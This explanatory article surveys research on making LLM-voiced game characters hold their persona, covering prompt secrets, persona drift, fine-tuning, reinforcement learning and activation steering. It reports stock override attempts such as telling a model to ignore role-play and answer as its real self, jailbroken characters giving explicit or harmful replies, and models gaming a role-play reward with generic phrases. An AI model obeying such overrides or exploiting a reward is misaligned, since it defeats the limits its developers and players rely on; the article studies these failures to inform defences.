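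No writer can foresee every question, and the model fills any gaps in the prompt. Epic Games gives the example of a restaurant cashier who mentions perfecting their craft in the kitchen. Epic suggests adding one line saying that the character only works the register and another naming the cook. Epic's editor helps creators find such gaps because, according to *Using the Prompt Editor Tool in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, it shows which prompt triggered a reply and which earlier messages influenced it. In a more serious case cited by Mian and colleagues, a project's developers found that short personality prompts "can't cover all scenarios" and that the model filled the gaps with violence they had not intended.

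### Giving a character the right facts

A film series has too much lore to paste into every prompt, so developers can keep it in a separate store and retrieve only what a conversation needs. In the usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the lore into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the player's question the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. Mian and colleagues found a store of lore or other knowledge in 18 of their 42 papers, but retrieval of this kind in only six.

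Facts also change during play. Epic's tool lets a creator's code add or remove prompts while the game runs, for instance to shift a character's personality as the story develops. When a player returns Brine's hat, the game can delete the line about the theft and add one about his gratitude. But the earlier conversation still contains his complaints, so the model may have him keep complaining. A careful designer would delete the old line and also state the change outright ("the player has just returned your hat").

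Retrieval selects passages by subject, so a question about the hat will fetch the passage that names the thief even if Brine hasn't learned the name. Licensed characters face this problem constantly, because their stories happen in a set order and players already know the endings. *TimeChara* (2024), an early test of the problem, included questions such as one asking a first-year Harry Potter who his wife is.

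*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary retrieval limits a character to what it could know at a given point in a story. The test used 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. Each question addressed a character at a particular point in the story and offered four answers and a refusal. Some asked about facts the character could know by then, and the rest about facts it could not know. With ordinary retrieval, the model answered 63.8% of the first group correctly but refused only 10.0% of the second, half the rate expected from choosing at random. Without retrieval, it refused 38.2% of the second group. Retrieval made the character better informed but also much more likely to answer questions it should have refused.

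Their remedy lists, for each fact, the characters who may know it because they took part, watched, belong to an organisation that shares the information, or live in a world where everyone knows it. The system searches only the facts the speaking character may know at that moment. It also stores scenes as the character experienced them, and prompts the model to admit ignorance when neither source supports an answer. Correct refusals rose to 81.2%, and correct answers to permitted questions reached 68.1%. When the researchers kept the same facts but lifted the restriction on who could see them, correct refusals fell to 49.8%. Without the stored facts, the system refused 93.1% of forbidden questions but correctly answered only 10.8% of permitted ones.

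The test favours this system in one respect, because the same labels determined which facts it could search and which answers counted as correct. The researchers had also checked those labels by hand. The result therefore shows how the system performs with good labels, and a studio would have to produce labels of that quality for its own lore. *BOOKMARKS* (2026) handles part of that work differently, recording beside each note the point in the story up to which it is current.

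### Secrets in the prompt

A writer might try keeping the thief's name in the prompt and adding that Brine doesn't know it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested almost the same approach. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model receives the Spanish sentence and a note of which languages the character speaks. A companion then asks what the mechanics said.

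A model might name the right object by luck, so Zhang gave every scene a twin in which only the hidden fact differed. The score subtracts one rate from the other:

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

On the net use measure, a model that guesses scores about zero and one that always reveals the secret scores 100 percentage points. Eleven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, averaged 66.7 points when the secret was spoken in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points when it was spoken out of the character's earshot.

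Ten of the 11 models recognised the restriction when asked separately, answering correctly in 87% to 100% of scenes that the character could not understand the language. Even in scenes where the models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-play across cultures, also separates recognising what a character cannot know from acting on it. A studio that checks only whether the model can state a character's limits would learn little about whether the character keeps to them in conversation.

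Zhang suggests that models learn this habit from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character failed to notice, so a model trained on them has seen many scenes written from an all-knowing point of view. In support of this, models leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to act as the scene's author and write the character's line.

The leading commercial models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested stayed at or below 9 points in all the main conditions. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26.0 points in the foreign-language test, but only 3.0 when it did more reasoning before answering, which a voice game may not have time for. The good scores also depended on how the prompt was written. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points on unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information. Changing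 the layout, system prompt, character description and question together took Google's commercial Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. Developers who edit a prompt, even just its layout, should therefore test again whether the character keeps its secrets.

Asking the model to first list what the character could perceive, then answer, cut leaks by about 65% on average, though some models put the secret in the list. Removing the secret worked completely. Zhang's software replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In the tests that covered hidden actions and private messages as well as speech, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still talked about what they were allowed to know.

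Brine's prompt should leave out the thief's name until he learns it. A "forbidden facts" list, which *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* proposes for suspects in a detective game, could backfire if it spells the facts out. But some secrets have to stay in the prompt. A murderer who lies about the murder has to lie consistently, and the model can hardly do that without knowing what happened. If the character is famous, the model also learned the whole plot during training, and editing the prompt can't remove that knowledge.

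### Why the persona loses its hold

The persona and the player's words are in the same prompt. Markers show which part came from the developer and which from the player, and suppliers train their models to give the developer's part priority, which makes this likely but not certain. *IHDec* (2026) examined a method that labels text inside the model by its source. Even with these labels, the model followed the developer's instructions less often when the user contradicted them, and did worst when the user had contradicted them twice over several turns. By then the conversation contained replies in the form the user wanted, and models readily continue a pattern they have just seen. Players who repeat a demand exploit this tendency, sometimes without knowing it.

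Friendly conversation weakens a persona too. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes three causes: earlier mistakes and distractions affect later replies, useful text gets lost as irrelevant text accumulates, and standing instructions lose influence as the conversation continues. In its example, a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "o", and the model follows the instruction in its first reply but not in its second.

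Some simple arithmetic shows the scale of the problem. If a persona has 600 tokens and each exchange adds 60, the persona's share of the text after *n* exchanges is

share = 600 / (600 + 60n)

The persona's share of the context falls to 50% after ten exchanges and 20% after 40. But its influence on the model's output depends on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. These weights add up to one, so more weight on the player's latest remark leaves less for everything else. A model could in principle keep most of the weight on the persona however long the conversation ran.

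Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked the total attention weight on the system prompt in one small part of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. The total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone therefore did not explain the drop, and the other speaker's text seemed to cause most of it. This is a narrow observation on an old model. Attention fell in the kind of conversation where models gradually stop following their instructions, but the study doesn't prove that one causes the other.

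### Measuring persona drift

The same paper reported an early measurement of persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned persona over a conversation. Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions. For example, one was told "Always reply in French" and the other was told to be constantly joyful. At each round they asked one copy a test question, and a short program scored the answer, in this case by checking whether it was in French. Over 200 conversations, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model drifted substantially from its instructions within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from how that copy talked. A game character might likewise start to sound like the player.

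One remedy tested was to repeat the system prompt before the user's messages. Another changed the attention weights directly, raising the prompt's total weight π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scaling down everything else to match. With π = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the prompt's share becomes about 0.45. Both methods reduced drift but made the model somewhat worse at a general knowledge test. Repetition worked better late in a conversation but took up space in the prompt. Studios that rent a model usually can't change its attention weights, so repetition is the option open to most studios.

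In later work, *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used fictional characters and newer models. They assigned eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, cut each one at ten points, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. This let them compare a character at the start with the same character an hour or so later. Another language model scored most of the answers and agreed reasonably well with a human on a sample of 250.

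Knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and the characters became more like the model's ordinary assistant. By the end, their replies contained 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguished them from the plain assistant's. None of the conversations came close to the maximum length the models accept, so the persona was still in the prompt. Larger models declined less, but the decline was measurable even in the largest.

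Models also stayed in character longer when people asked about the character's life and opinions than when they asked for a recipe or a travel plan. Brine should therefore hold up better with a player who asks about his hat than with one who asks him for general information.

As models drifted out of character, they went back to refusing harmful questions, which a studio might welcome. At the start, models playing characters had answered more of these questions than the plain assistant did. One model playing Lestat described how to hurt someone, but refused the same question after 102 rounds. If a tester sees fewer dangerous replies late in a session, the reason may be that the character has weakened.

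*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of evidence on more recent models. It reports 1,200 conversations in which one of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Every four turns, the models rated the student's visible symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 within 28 turns, only 14 of which were the student's, even though nobody had tried to make the student act differently.

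The researchers compared several ways of slowing the decline:

| What the model received during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in persona | 22–27% |
| The whole persona again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the particular behaviors that had drifted | 87% |

None of these methods stopped the drift. Intervening only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule, so a game could resend the persona every few exchanges without any monitoring. The 87% figure probably overstates how well the third method works, because a separate model wrote the instructions using the student's item-by-item ratings, and the same ratings then measured success. The method may also be harder to apply to Brine, because no clinical scale exists for vanity.

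A model can drift away from the assistant persona as well as toward it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal state of three models that had no character to play, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models remained recognisably assistants while they helped with code and writing. They moved away from that persona, without any deliberate attack, when the conversation was about a user's emotional troubles or whether AI is self-aware. A conversation seems to pull a model toward the kind of speaker who would normally take part in it. If so, a child who confides in Brine about a bad week may change him as much as a player who insults him, although the experiment did not involve game characters.

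Drift probably explains little of what happened with Vader. The clips appeared within hours, and a Fortnite match leaves little time for a long conversation. RyzaChat invites players to talk to one character for weeks, so the character has far more opportunity to drift, depending on how much of the past conversation the app sends back to the model.

### Whether tighter prompts help

*Symbolically Scaffolded Play* tested whether players benefit from a longer, stricter prompt. Ten university students played a spoken detective game, *The Interview*, in which GPT-4o voiced a senior detective and two suspects. Each student played for about 30 minutes with a strict prompt and 30 minutes with a loose one, without knowing which was which. Half started with the strict prompt and half with the loose one. The strict prompt specified traits, relationships, timelines and rules of behavior, including phrases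 that would make a suspect defensive or remorseful. The loose prompt gave only a general description of each role.

After each session, the students rated 28 statements from 1 to 5. The strict version averaged 4.28 and the loose one 4.07, a difference that could easily be chance, and no single statement showed a reliable difference either. Players called the strict characters "steady" but sometimes "on-rails", and the loose ones "livelier" but sometimes confusing. They did notice delays and contradictions. With ten players, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, so it rules out only a large one for first-time players.

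The researchers then redesigned the strict prompt so that software selected the relevant rules and lore for each question. They compared the two designs on 60 scripted questions, with GPT-4o as judge. The detective, whose job is to keep the case on track, became more consistent. Mark, a suspect who makes a false confession, became less varied and less relevant. The paper is inconsistent about the other suspect, Sarah, grouping her with Mark in one place and reporting a neutral effect in another. GPT-4o was judging its own replies, so these scores are weaker evidence than the players' ratings. Still, the pattern is plausible, because repetition does little harm to a quest-giver but soon makes a suspect with a narrow set of permitted answers sound scripted.

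None of these players was trying to break the characters, so the study provides no evidence on whether a strict prompt resists attack, which is what a licensor would most want to know. Resistance to attack alone might justify a strict prompt, even if ordinary players can't tell the difference.

The wider literature is little help with hostile players. Mian and colleagues reviewed 42 papers and describe persona prompts, the usual safeguard in them, as needing few resources but vulnerable to hostile input. Only 20 of the papers concern characters that players meet, and the others include agents that carry out tasks in Minecraft. Two papers discuss players who jailbreak characters. Eight list player-facing safety as an open problem, while 24 list response time and 33 list the difficulty of evaluation. The two systems with a working guardrail are a murder mystery and a child-safety game, and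 nobody had stress-tested the child-safety game against hostile players.

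## Training or steering a model to hold a character

A developer can also change the model itself, so that it is likely to talk like Captain Brine even when the prompt barely mentions the character's way of talking. This takes more work than writing a prompt, and the developer needs access to the model or a supplier who offers the service. Mian and colleagues found fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) in 12 of the 42 papers they reviewed.

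### Fine-tuning on a character's dialogue

A developer who fine-tunes a model starts with a finished one and a set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt *x* with the reply *y* that the character should give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = − Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model gives each token of the character's reply a higher probability. After enough examples of Brine insulting people's seamanship, the model becomes likely to answer rudeness in general with an insult about seamanship.

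Most game projects use a cheaper variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 64, B and A together hold about 524,000, or about 3% as many. The developer can save these two tables, known as an adapter, as a separate file.

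In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained nine characters this way, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, though without LoRA. They started with a written profile of each character, usually the Wikipedia page. They then used GPT-3.5 to come up with scenes that probably happened in the character's life and to write each one as a script with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. The average character had about 1,600 scenes and 754,000 words. The researchers trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each character's scenes, which took about an hour per character on eight data-centre graphics processors.

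The scripts alone did not teach the characters what they shouldn't know. When the researchers asked their Beethoven how to write a sorting program in Python, he explained it. They then added "protective scenes", in which someone keeps questioning the character about things outside his time and he reacts with confusion. After retraining with fewer than 100 of these scenes per character, Beethoven apologised and said he didn't understand the question, and the characters also professed ignorance about subjects the scenes had not covered. ChatGPT, prompted to play Beethoven, said it had never heard of Python but went on to compare sorting algorithms with composing.

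For Brine, the protective examples would include questions about phone batteries and satellite navigation, and requests to read signposts. A studio would also want examples in which he readily answers questions about tides and rigging, because otherwise the model might learn to act confused about boats too.

GPT-3.5 rated the trained characters above two prompted models of the same size and about level with ChatGPT, although they reflected their characters' values less well. These ratings are weak evidence because GPT-3.5 also wrote the scenes used to train the characters. ChatGPT, playing an interviewer, put some pressure on the characters by asking harsh questions and following up when they dodged them. But hostile players do other things, such as telling Beethoven that he is a computer program.

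A licensor usually has the scripts, which are a better source than Wikipedia. ChatHaruhi, another early project, combined original script lines with simulated conversations to make 54,000 dialogues for 32 anime characters, according to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations. SpiralAI similarly used the Atelier scripts for Ryza.

### Small models that play one character

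A model that only has to play a merchant needs less knowledge than a general assistant, so it can be much smaller. Andreasen and Esterle (2025), in *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, built such models to run on a player's own computer. The persona is in the weights, while facts about the game world and records of past conversations are kept in separate memory stores. One merchant model can therefore play every merchant in the game, each with different memories. Switching from one merchant to another took less than 0.03 seconds.

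In their procedure, a developer writes only 10 to 20 exchanges by hand and fine-tunes a first model on them with LoRA. That model generates more exchanges, people check them, and the final model is trained on the result. For the merchant, the researchers made a small set of about 115 checked exchanges and a large set of about 564, and trained three open models of different sizes on each.

An automated judge then marked 100 answers from each merchant, counting a refusal as correct when the question was outside the merchant's knowledge:

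| Base model | Correct after training on the small set | Correct after training on the large set |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2, the smallest | 16% | 9% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 55% | 39% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 93% | Lower than 93% |

The merchant characters performed worse when their models were trained on more data. Andreasen and Esterle suspect that the generated exchanges contained noise, or that the models had learned them too closely to handle new questions. A studio would do better to have a writer polish a hundred exchanges than to generate thousands.

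The best merchant ran on an ordinary gaming PC with an older graphics card. It began replying in about 0.1 seconds and finished in 5.5. It needed about 4.2 gigabytes of graphics memory, leaving less for the game. A compressed version used a quarter of the disk space but took almost 35 seconds per reply. Running the model locally also avoids the processing fee for each reply.

A score of 93% is good for a model this size, but it would worry a licensor. If ordinary questions were as hard as the test questions, a player who asked the merchant 50 questions would get three or four wrong answers. Andreasen and Esterle didn't test the merchants with human players, hostile or friendly. They also compared the fine-tuned merchants only with one another, so their results don't show how much better the merchant was than the same model with a good prompt.

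*Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned system, ChatNPC, scored 26.5% higher than a base model with examples in its prompt and 20.1% higher than a model set up for role-play. The metric was ROUGE-WE, which measures how close a reply's words are in meaning to those of a reference reply. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write like its dataset, so ChatNPC was likely to do well on a test of resemblance to that dataset. The gain is probably real, but it shows little about how the character would handle a question that no writer expected.

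### When the player says to stop acting

The most useful test against uncooperative users comes from work on assistants, not game characters. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained 11 personas into three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The personas were styles of speech and behavior, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful, and none had a biography or a secret to keep.

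For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, for instance that the speaker likes to tease people gently. A larger model read the statements and answered a range of questions in character, while the small model answered the same questions plainly. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model, raising the probability of the larger model's answers relative to the plain ones. Finally, the small model wrote 12,000 texts in which it described its own character or talked to a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on those texts.

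The researchers then tried to make the models drop their personas. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate program, trained to recognise the 11 personas, classified each reply by persona. Models given a persona only in a system prompt often went back to answering as the ordinary helpful assistant. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average across the three models.

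A plausible reason is that an instruction to stop acting returns a model to its default behavior, and training had changed that default. A model that plays Brine only because of its prompt can go back to answering as an assistant, but one that a studio has trained thoroughly enough will still answer as the pirate when a player demands to talk to the real speaker behind him.

Another test checked whether a trained model could recover from a slip, which can otherwise spread through a conversation. The untrained model wrote the first reply as an ordinary assistant, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more." The fully trained models scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on the recognition program, where 1 is perfect, and models that had skipped the last training stage scored between 0.66 and 0.84. The texts that a model writes about its own character seem to help it recover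 after a slip, and a persona prompt often fails to do this.

The attacks were fairly mild. Each was a fixed sentence, and nobody adapted it after it failed, the way players do. The recognition program scored only manner, so a slur in a sarcastic tone would have counted as a success. In one encouraging example from the paper, the model stayed sarcastic while refusing an unsafe request. Asked where to buy steroids, it declined with a joke about the user becoming "the next Arnold Schwarzenegger", which is how a licensor would want a character to refuse. However, fine-tuning did not stop real players from getting explicit replies from Ryza.

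### Rewarding consistency over a conversation

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model good replies one at a time. Reinforcement learning lets the model hold whole conversations, scores what it says and makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. That should help reduce persona drift, which only appears over many turns.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used it on simulated patients, students and chat partners. Researchers use such simulations to train AI counsellors and tutors, and a simulated patient is useless if one kind remark cures the depression. The main score was

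C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

Here P is the persona prompt, rₜ is the speaker's reply at turn *t*, and T is the number of replies. J is 1 if the judge, another language model, finds the reply consistent with the persona, and 0 if it doesn't. If Brine gives ten replies and reads a signpost aloud in two of them, C is 0.8. During training, the model receives the judge's verdict after each reply, and the judge sees the conversation so far.

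The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one step. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for the patients and 20.6% for the students. These gains were larger than those from ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and consistency stayed high as conversations grew longer, in a test of up to 60 turns. If the gains are relative to the scores the researchers measured for the same model before training, consistency after training was about 0.98 out of 1 in open conversation, 0.90 for the patients and 0.99 for the students.

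Scores that close to the maximum depend as much on the judge as on the speakers. The judge agreed with human raters in 77% to 80% of cases, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The raters agreed with each other slightly less often, so the judge was no worse than a person, but people evidently disagree about what counts as consistent. The test also reused existing personas, and a new character might score lower.

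The other speaker in these conversations was never hostile. It was a teacher, a counsellor or someone making small talk, played by a model that the researchers left unchanged. A counsellor still pushes a depressed patient out of character by being kind, and a teacher may talk a student out of a preferred way of learning. The training helped against this gentle pressure, but it has not been shown to help against a player who repeats a demand ten times or claims to be the developer.

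### Scoring well without being in character

A model trained this way learns whatever earns the score, and the formula for C can reward behavior that nobody wanted. If Brine answers every question with "The sea is a cruel mistress," he scores a perfect 1 because nothing in his persona contradicts the line. He would also score 1 if he recommended consuming only water for a week, unless the persona prompt forbids it, because the score measures consistency and not harm.

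*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shortcut during training. The models kept producing stock gestures, thoughts and lines that would fit almost any character, while their rewards kept rising. The scoring model gave high scores to replies with these phrases, and the training algorithm gave every token in a high-scoring reply the same credit, whether or not it had anything to do with the character.

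The table gives their results on a role-play test called CoSER, scored out of 100. All the models are versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The three trained with reinforcement learning also had to reason about the scene before answering, so the training isn't the only difference between them and the untrained model.

| Training | Average score | Character fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 37.4 |
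| Reinforcement learning that compares replies with one another (CPO) | 41.9 | 28.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 45.8 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with extra credit for character-specific words (RAPO) | 47.7 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning on CoSER's own dialogues | 49.0 | 45.2 |

With the standard algorithm, the average score rose by 4.5 points, but fidelity to the character fell by 3. The characters became more human and their stories more coherent. A studio that looked only at the average would have missed the drop in fidelity.

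The remedy, role-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), tries to find the words that depend on the character. For each token in a reply, software computes the model's uncertainty about the next token twice, with the character's profile removed and with it in place:

sₜ = H(without profile) − H(with profile)

H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. After "I have sunk better ships by", Brine's profile makes "sneezing" much more likely and entropy falls, so sₜ is large. For a word such as "the", the profile changes almost nothing, so sₜ is close to zero. If the reply scored well, tokens where sₜ is far from zero, in either direction, get up to 20% more credit. If it scored badly, those tokens get up to 10% less blame, so that training doesn't steer the model away from attempting the character at all.

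RAPO restored fidelity to about its original level in this model and raised it by 3.6 points in a smaller one. In a Llama model, the standard algorithm did slightly better on fidelity than RAPO. Five doctoral students who compared replies preferred RAPO to the other reinforcement learning methods only 55% to 60% of the time. RAPO also takes more compute, because the model has to process every training reply twice.

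Other projects change the score itself. *CRPO* (2026) rewards a reply's style separately from how well it does its task, and *Character-R1* (2026) uses rewards that software can check more objectively. With either approach, somebody still has to define what it means to be Brine in terms a machine can score.

The result in the last row of the table is weaker evidence for plain fine-tuning than it looks, because that model had trained on dialogues much like those in the test. On two other role-play tests, it scored below the untrained model. That matters a great deal for a model meant to play any character, but less for one that only plays Brine, provided that the writers' examples resemble what players will say to him. Hostile players make that condition harder to meet because they deliberately say things unlike the examples.

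### Steering the model's internal state

A developer can also adjust the model while it writes, without changing its weights. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to traits. If activations shift in one direction when the model flatters people, pushing them further in that direction tends to produce more flattery.

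Researchers at Anthropic developed a way of finding such directions, which they called persona vectors, in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the procedure. It begins with the name of a trait and a short description. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and the target model answers questions under both. Software records the activations at a chosen layer and averages them over each reply. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups:

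v = (average over replies that show the trait) − (average over replies that suppress it)

While the model writes, the software then changes the activations *h* at that layer for every token:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α adds the trait, a negative one suppresses it, and zero leaves the model as it was. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and Brine's vain replies average (4, 1) and his modest ones (1, 2). Then v is (3, −1). If the current state is (2, 2), an α of 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 1.5), which lies between the two averages. An α of 3 moves it to (11, −1), far from any state produced by either kind of reply. The later layers have never processed such a state, so the text degenerates.

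In an example from Maiya and colleagues, a model steered to be sarcastic answered a question about vaccines in capitals and strung dozens of words together with hyphens. When another model compared replies, it rated those from trained personas as more coherent than those from steered ones in 78% to 94% of cases.

Steering holds up fairly well when users tell the model to stop playing its character. In the same tests with the eight instructions, it was much more robust than a prompt on two of the three models but did poorly on the third. A player's words can't remove the vector, because the software adds it again at every token. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that nearly all tests of steering use a single question and answer. Steering is still mostly untested against a player who spends half an hour trying to break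 the character.

### Traits and facts

Bas and Novak's results make steering look unsuitable for a famous character. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried 50 behaviors on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They included personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, and real people such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored how well each reply showed the target behavior, from 0 to 100:

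| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering a model along a direction can make it more outgoing, and could make Brine vainer, but it can't supply facts about a character, such as Marie Curie's biography, Brine's hat or the year he lives in.

Steered replies were also less relevant, averaging 44 against about 80 for prompted ones, and less coherent, averaging 49 against about 88. These averages may understate how well steering can work, since the researchers tried a wide range of strengths and only one layer. As the steering strength α increased, the trait grew stronger, peaked and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. The size of the gap between the two groups of replies didn't predict how well steering would work. The best α differed between behaviors,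 so a developer has to find it by trial for each trait.

Theatrical characters may be especially hard to produce by steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text broke down sooner and more sharply when steering pushed a model toward an extreme persona than when it pushed toward neutral behavior. Tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict this breakdown, so a studio would have to check the character's lines directly.

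A character also has more than one trait. The textbook describes an experiment with ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions. Adding two vectors combined their effects, but unevenly. Together, the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised measured extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites other work in which the personality directions overlapped, so that changing one trait would disturb another. Turning up Brine's vanity might unintentionally make him crueller to children.

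Steering may be more useful to a studio for removing a tendency than for creating a character. Bas and Novak found sycophancy among the easiest behaviors to steer, and the suspects who confessed too readily in detective games had a similar weakness. A small negative α on a sycophancy vector might make a suspect harder to persuade, while the prompt supplied his alibi, though none of these studies tried this in a game.

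A persona vector can also provide a warning before the model replies. Once the model has read the player's message, software can measure how far the activations point along *v*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this measurement predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply. A voice game could use it to switch to a scripted line without waiting for a bad reply to finish.

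### Revising or withdrawing a character

A new film may give Brine a daughter, or the licensor may decide that Brine no longer jokes about drowning, or may end the licence. A writer can make the first two changes to a prompt in minutes. Changing a trained character requires new examples, another training run and another round of testing. The examples and testing take more work than the training run, which took Shao and colleagues only an hour per character in 2023.

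Storing facts outside the weights makes a character easier to update. In Andreasen and Esterle's design, a developer could add a new fact, such as the character having a daughter, to the memory store without retraining the model. The persona itself is fixed, and they leave changing it during play to future work. Training for consistency makes such changes harder. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes, since a speaker who grows or changes his mind no longer matches the original description. A villain who repents in the last act would need a new persona prompt at the right moment, or a second model.

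If a character exists as a separate adapter, the studio can withdraw it by deleting the file. Withdrawal is harder if training has mixed the character into a model with other uses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward used to train a "Nerdy" chatbot personality favoured talk of goblins and other creatures, and how the habit spread to replies given without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but mentions of goblins rose again in the next model, GPT-5.5, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. If a licensed character's catchphrases spread in the same way, they could keep appearing in a supplier's other products after the licence had ended, and the licensor would object. A studio can lower that risk by training the character separately and never reusing its conversations to train anything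 else.

A small model on the player's own computer would answer quickly and cost nothing per reply, but the licensor couldn't switch it off. The studio could stop distributing the model but couldn't reliably delete copies that players already have. Players who extracted Ryza's art and voice clips from her game would presumably also copy a model. Anyone with the files could remove the game's filters, retrain the model, or steer it toward a trait its makers tried to suppress.

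Steering is the easiest of these methods to reverse. Setting α to zero removes the trait at once, and a developer can compute a new vector from a new description without retraining the model. But the studio needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models seldom give. *VSPO* (2026) notes that results also depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how the developer built the vector. Adapters and vectors are both specific to the model they were made for. A studio that changes models, as Epic did between Vader and its tool for creators, has to remake them and retest the character, though it can reuse the writers' dialogue as training examples.

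## When playing the part conflicts with the model's own limits

Studios usually build a character on a model that its supplier has already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, but some characters are meant to be unhelpful, dishonest and harmful.

Suppose the harbourmaster, a smiling woman who blackmails half the town, stole Captain Brine's hat. When a player accuses her, she should lie, and perhaps remark how sad it would be if the player's boat failed its inspection. A model can make her too soft, so that she apologises and hands back the hat. It can also treat her villainy as permission for real harm, and explain how to blackmail a classmate when a player asks. The explanation is worse than the apology, which only spoils the story, because it could hurt somebody outside the game, even though it sounds exactly like her.

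### How well models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured the softening. They took scenes from the collection behind the CoSER role-play test, had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels, and chose 200 characters from each level. Each model received a character's profile, the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Language models then rated the portrayals. They listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

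S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The T term compensates for the extra chances to slip in a long scene. If the harbourmaster speaks six times and the rater deducts 3 for her apology and 1 for a lapse in tone, she scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6.

| Moral level | Negative trait labels among the 200 characters | Average score |
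|---|---|---|
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 2 | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 89 | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 514 | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 934 | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in score comes between flawed heroes and egoists. Villains had over 400 more negative labels than egoists but scored only 0.09 lower. Models seem to do worse as soon as a character puts self-interest first, and outright malice lowers the score only slightly more.

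The models often replaced cunning with anger. In one scene, a fairy queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with shoving, and the rater deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote a tense battle of wits and lost 8 points. A Darth Vader who shouted insults might pass a safety filter, but he would hardly resemble Lucasfilm's character.

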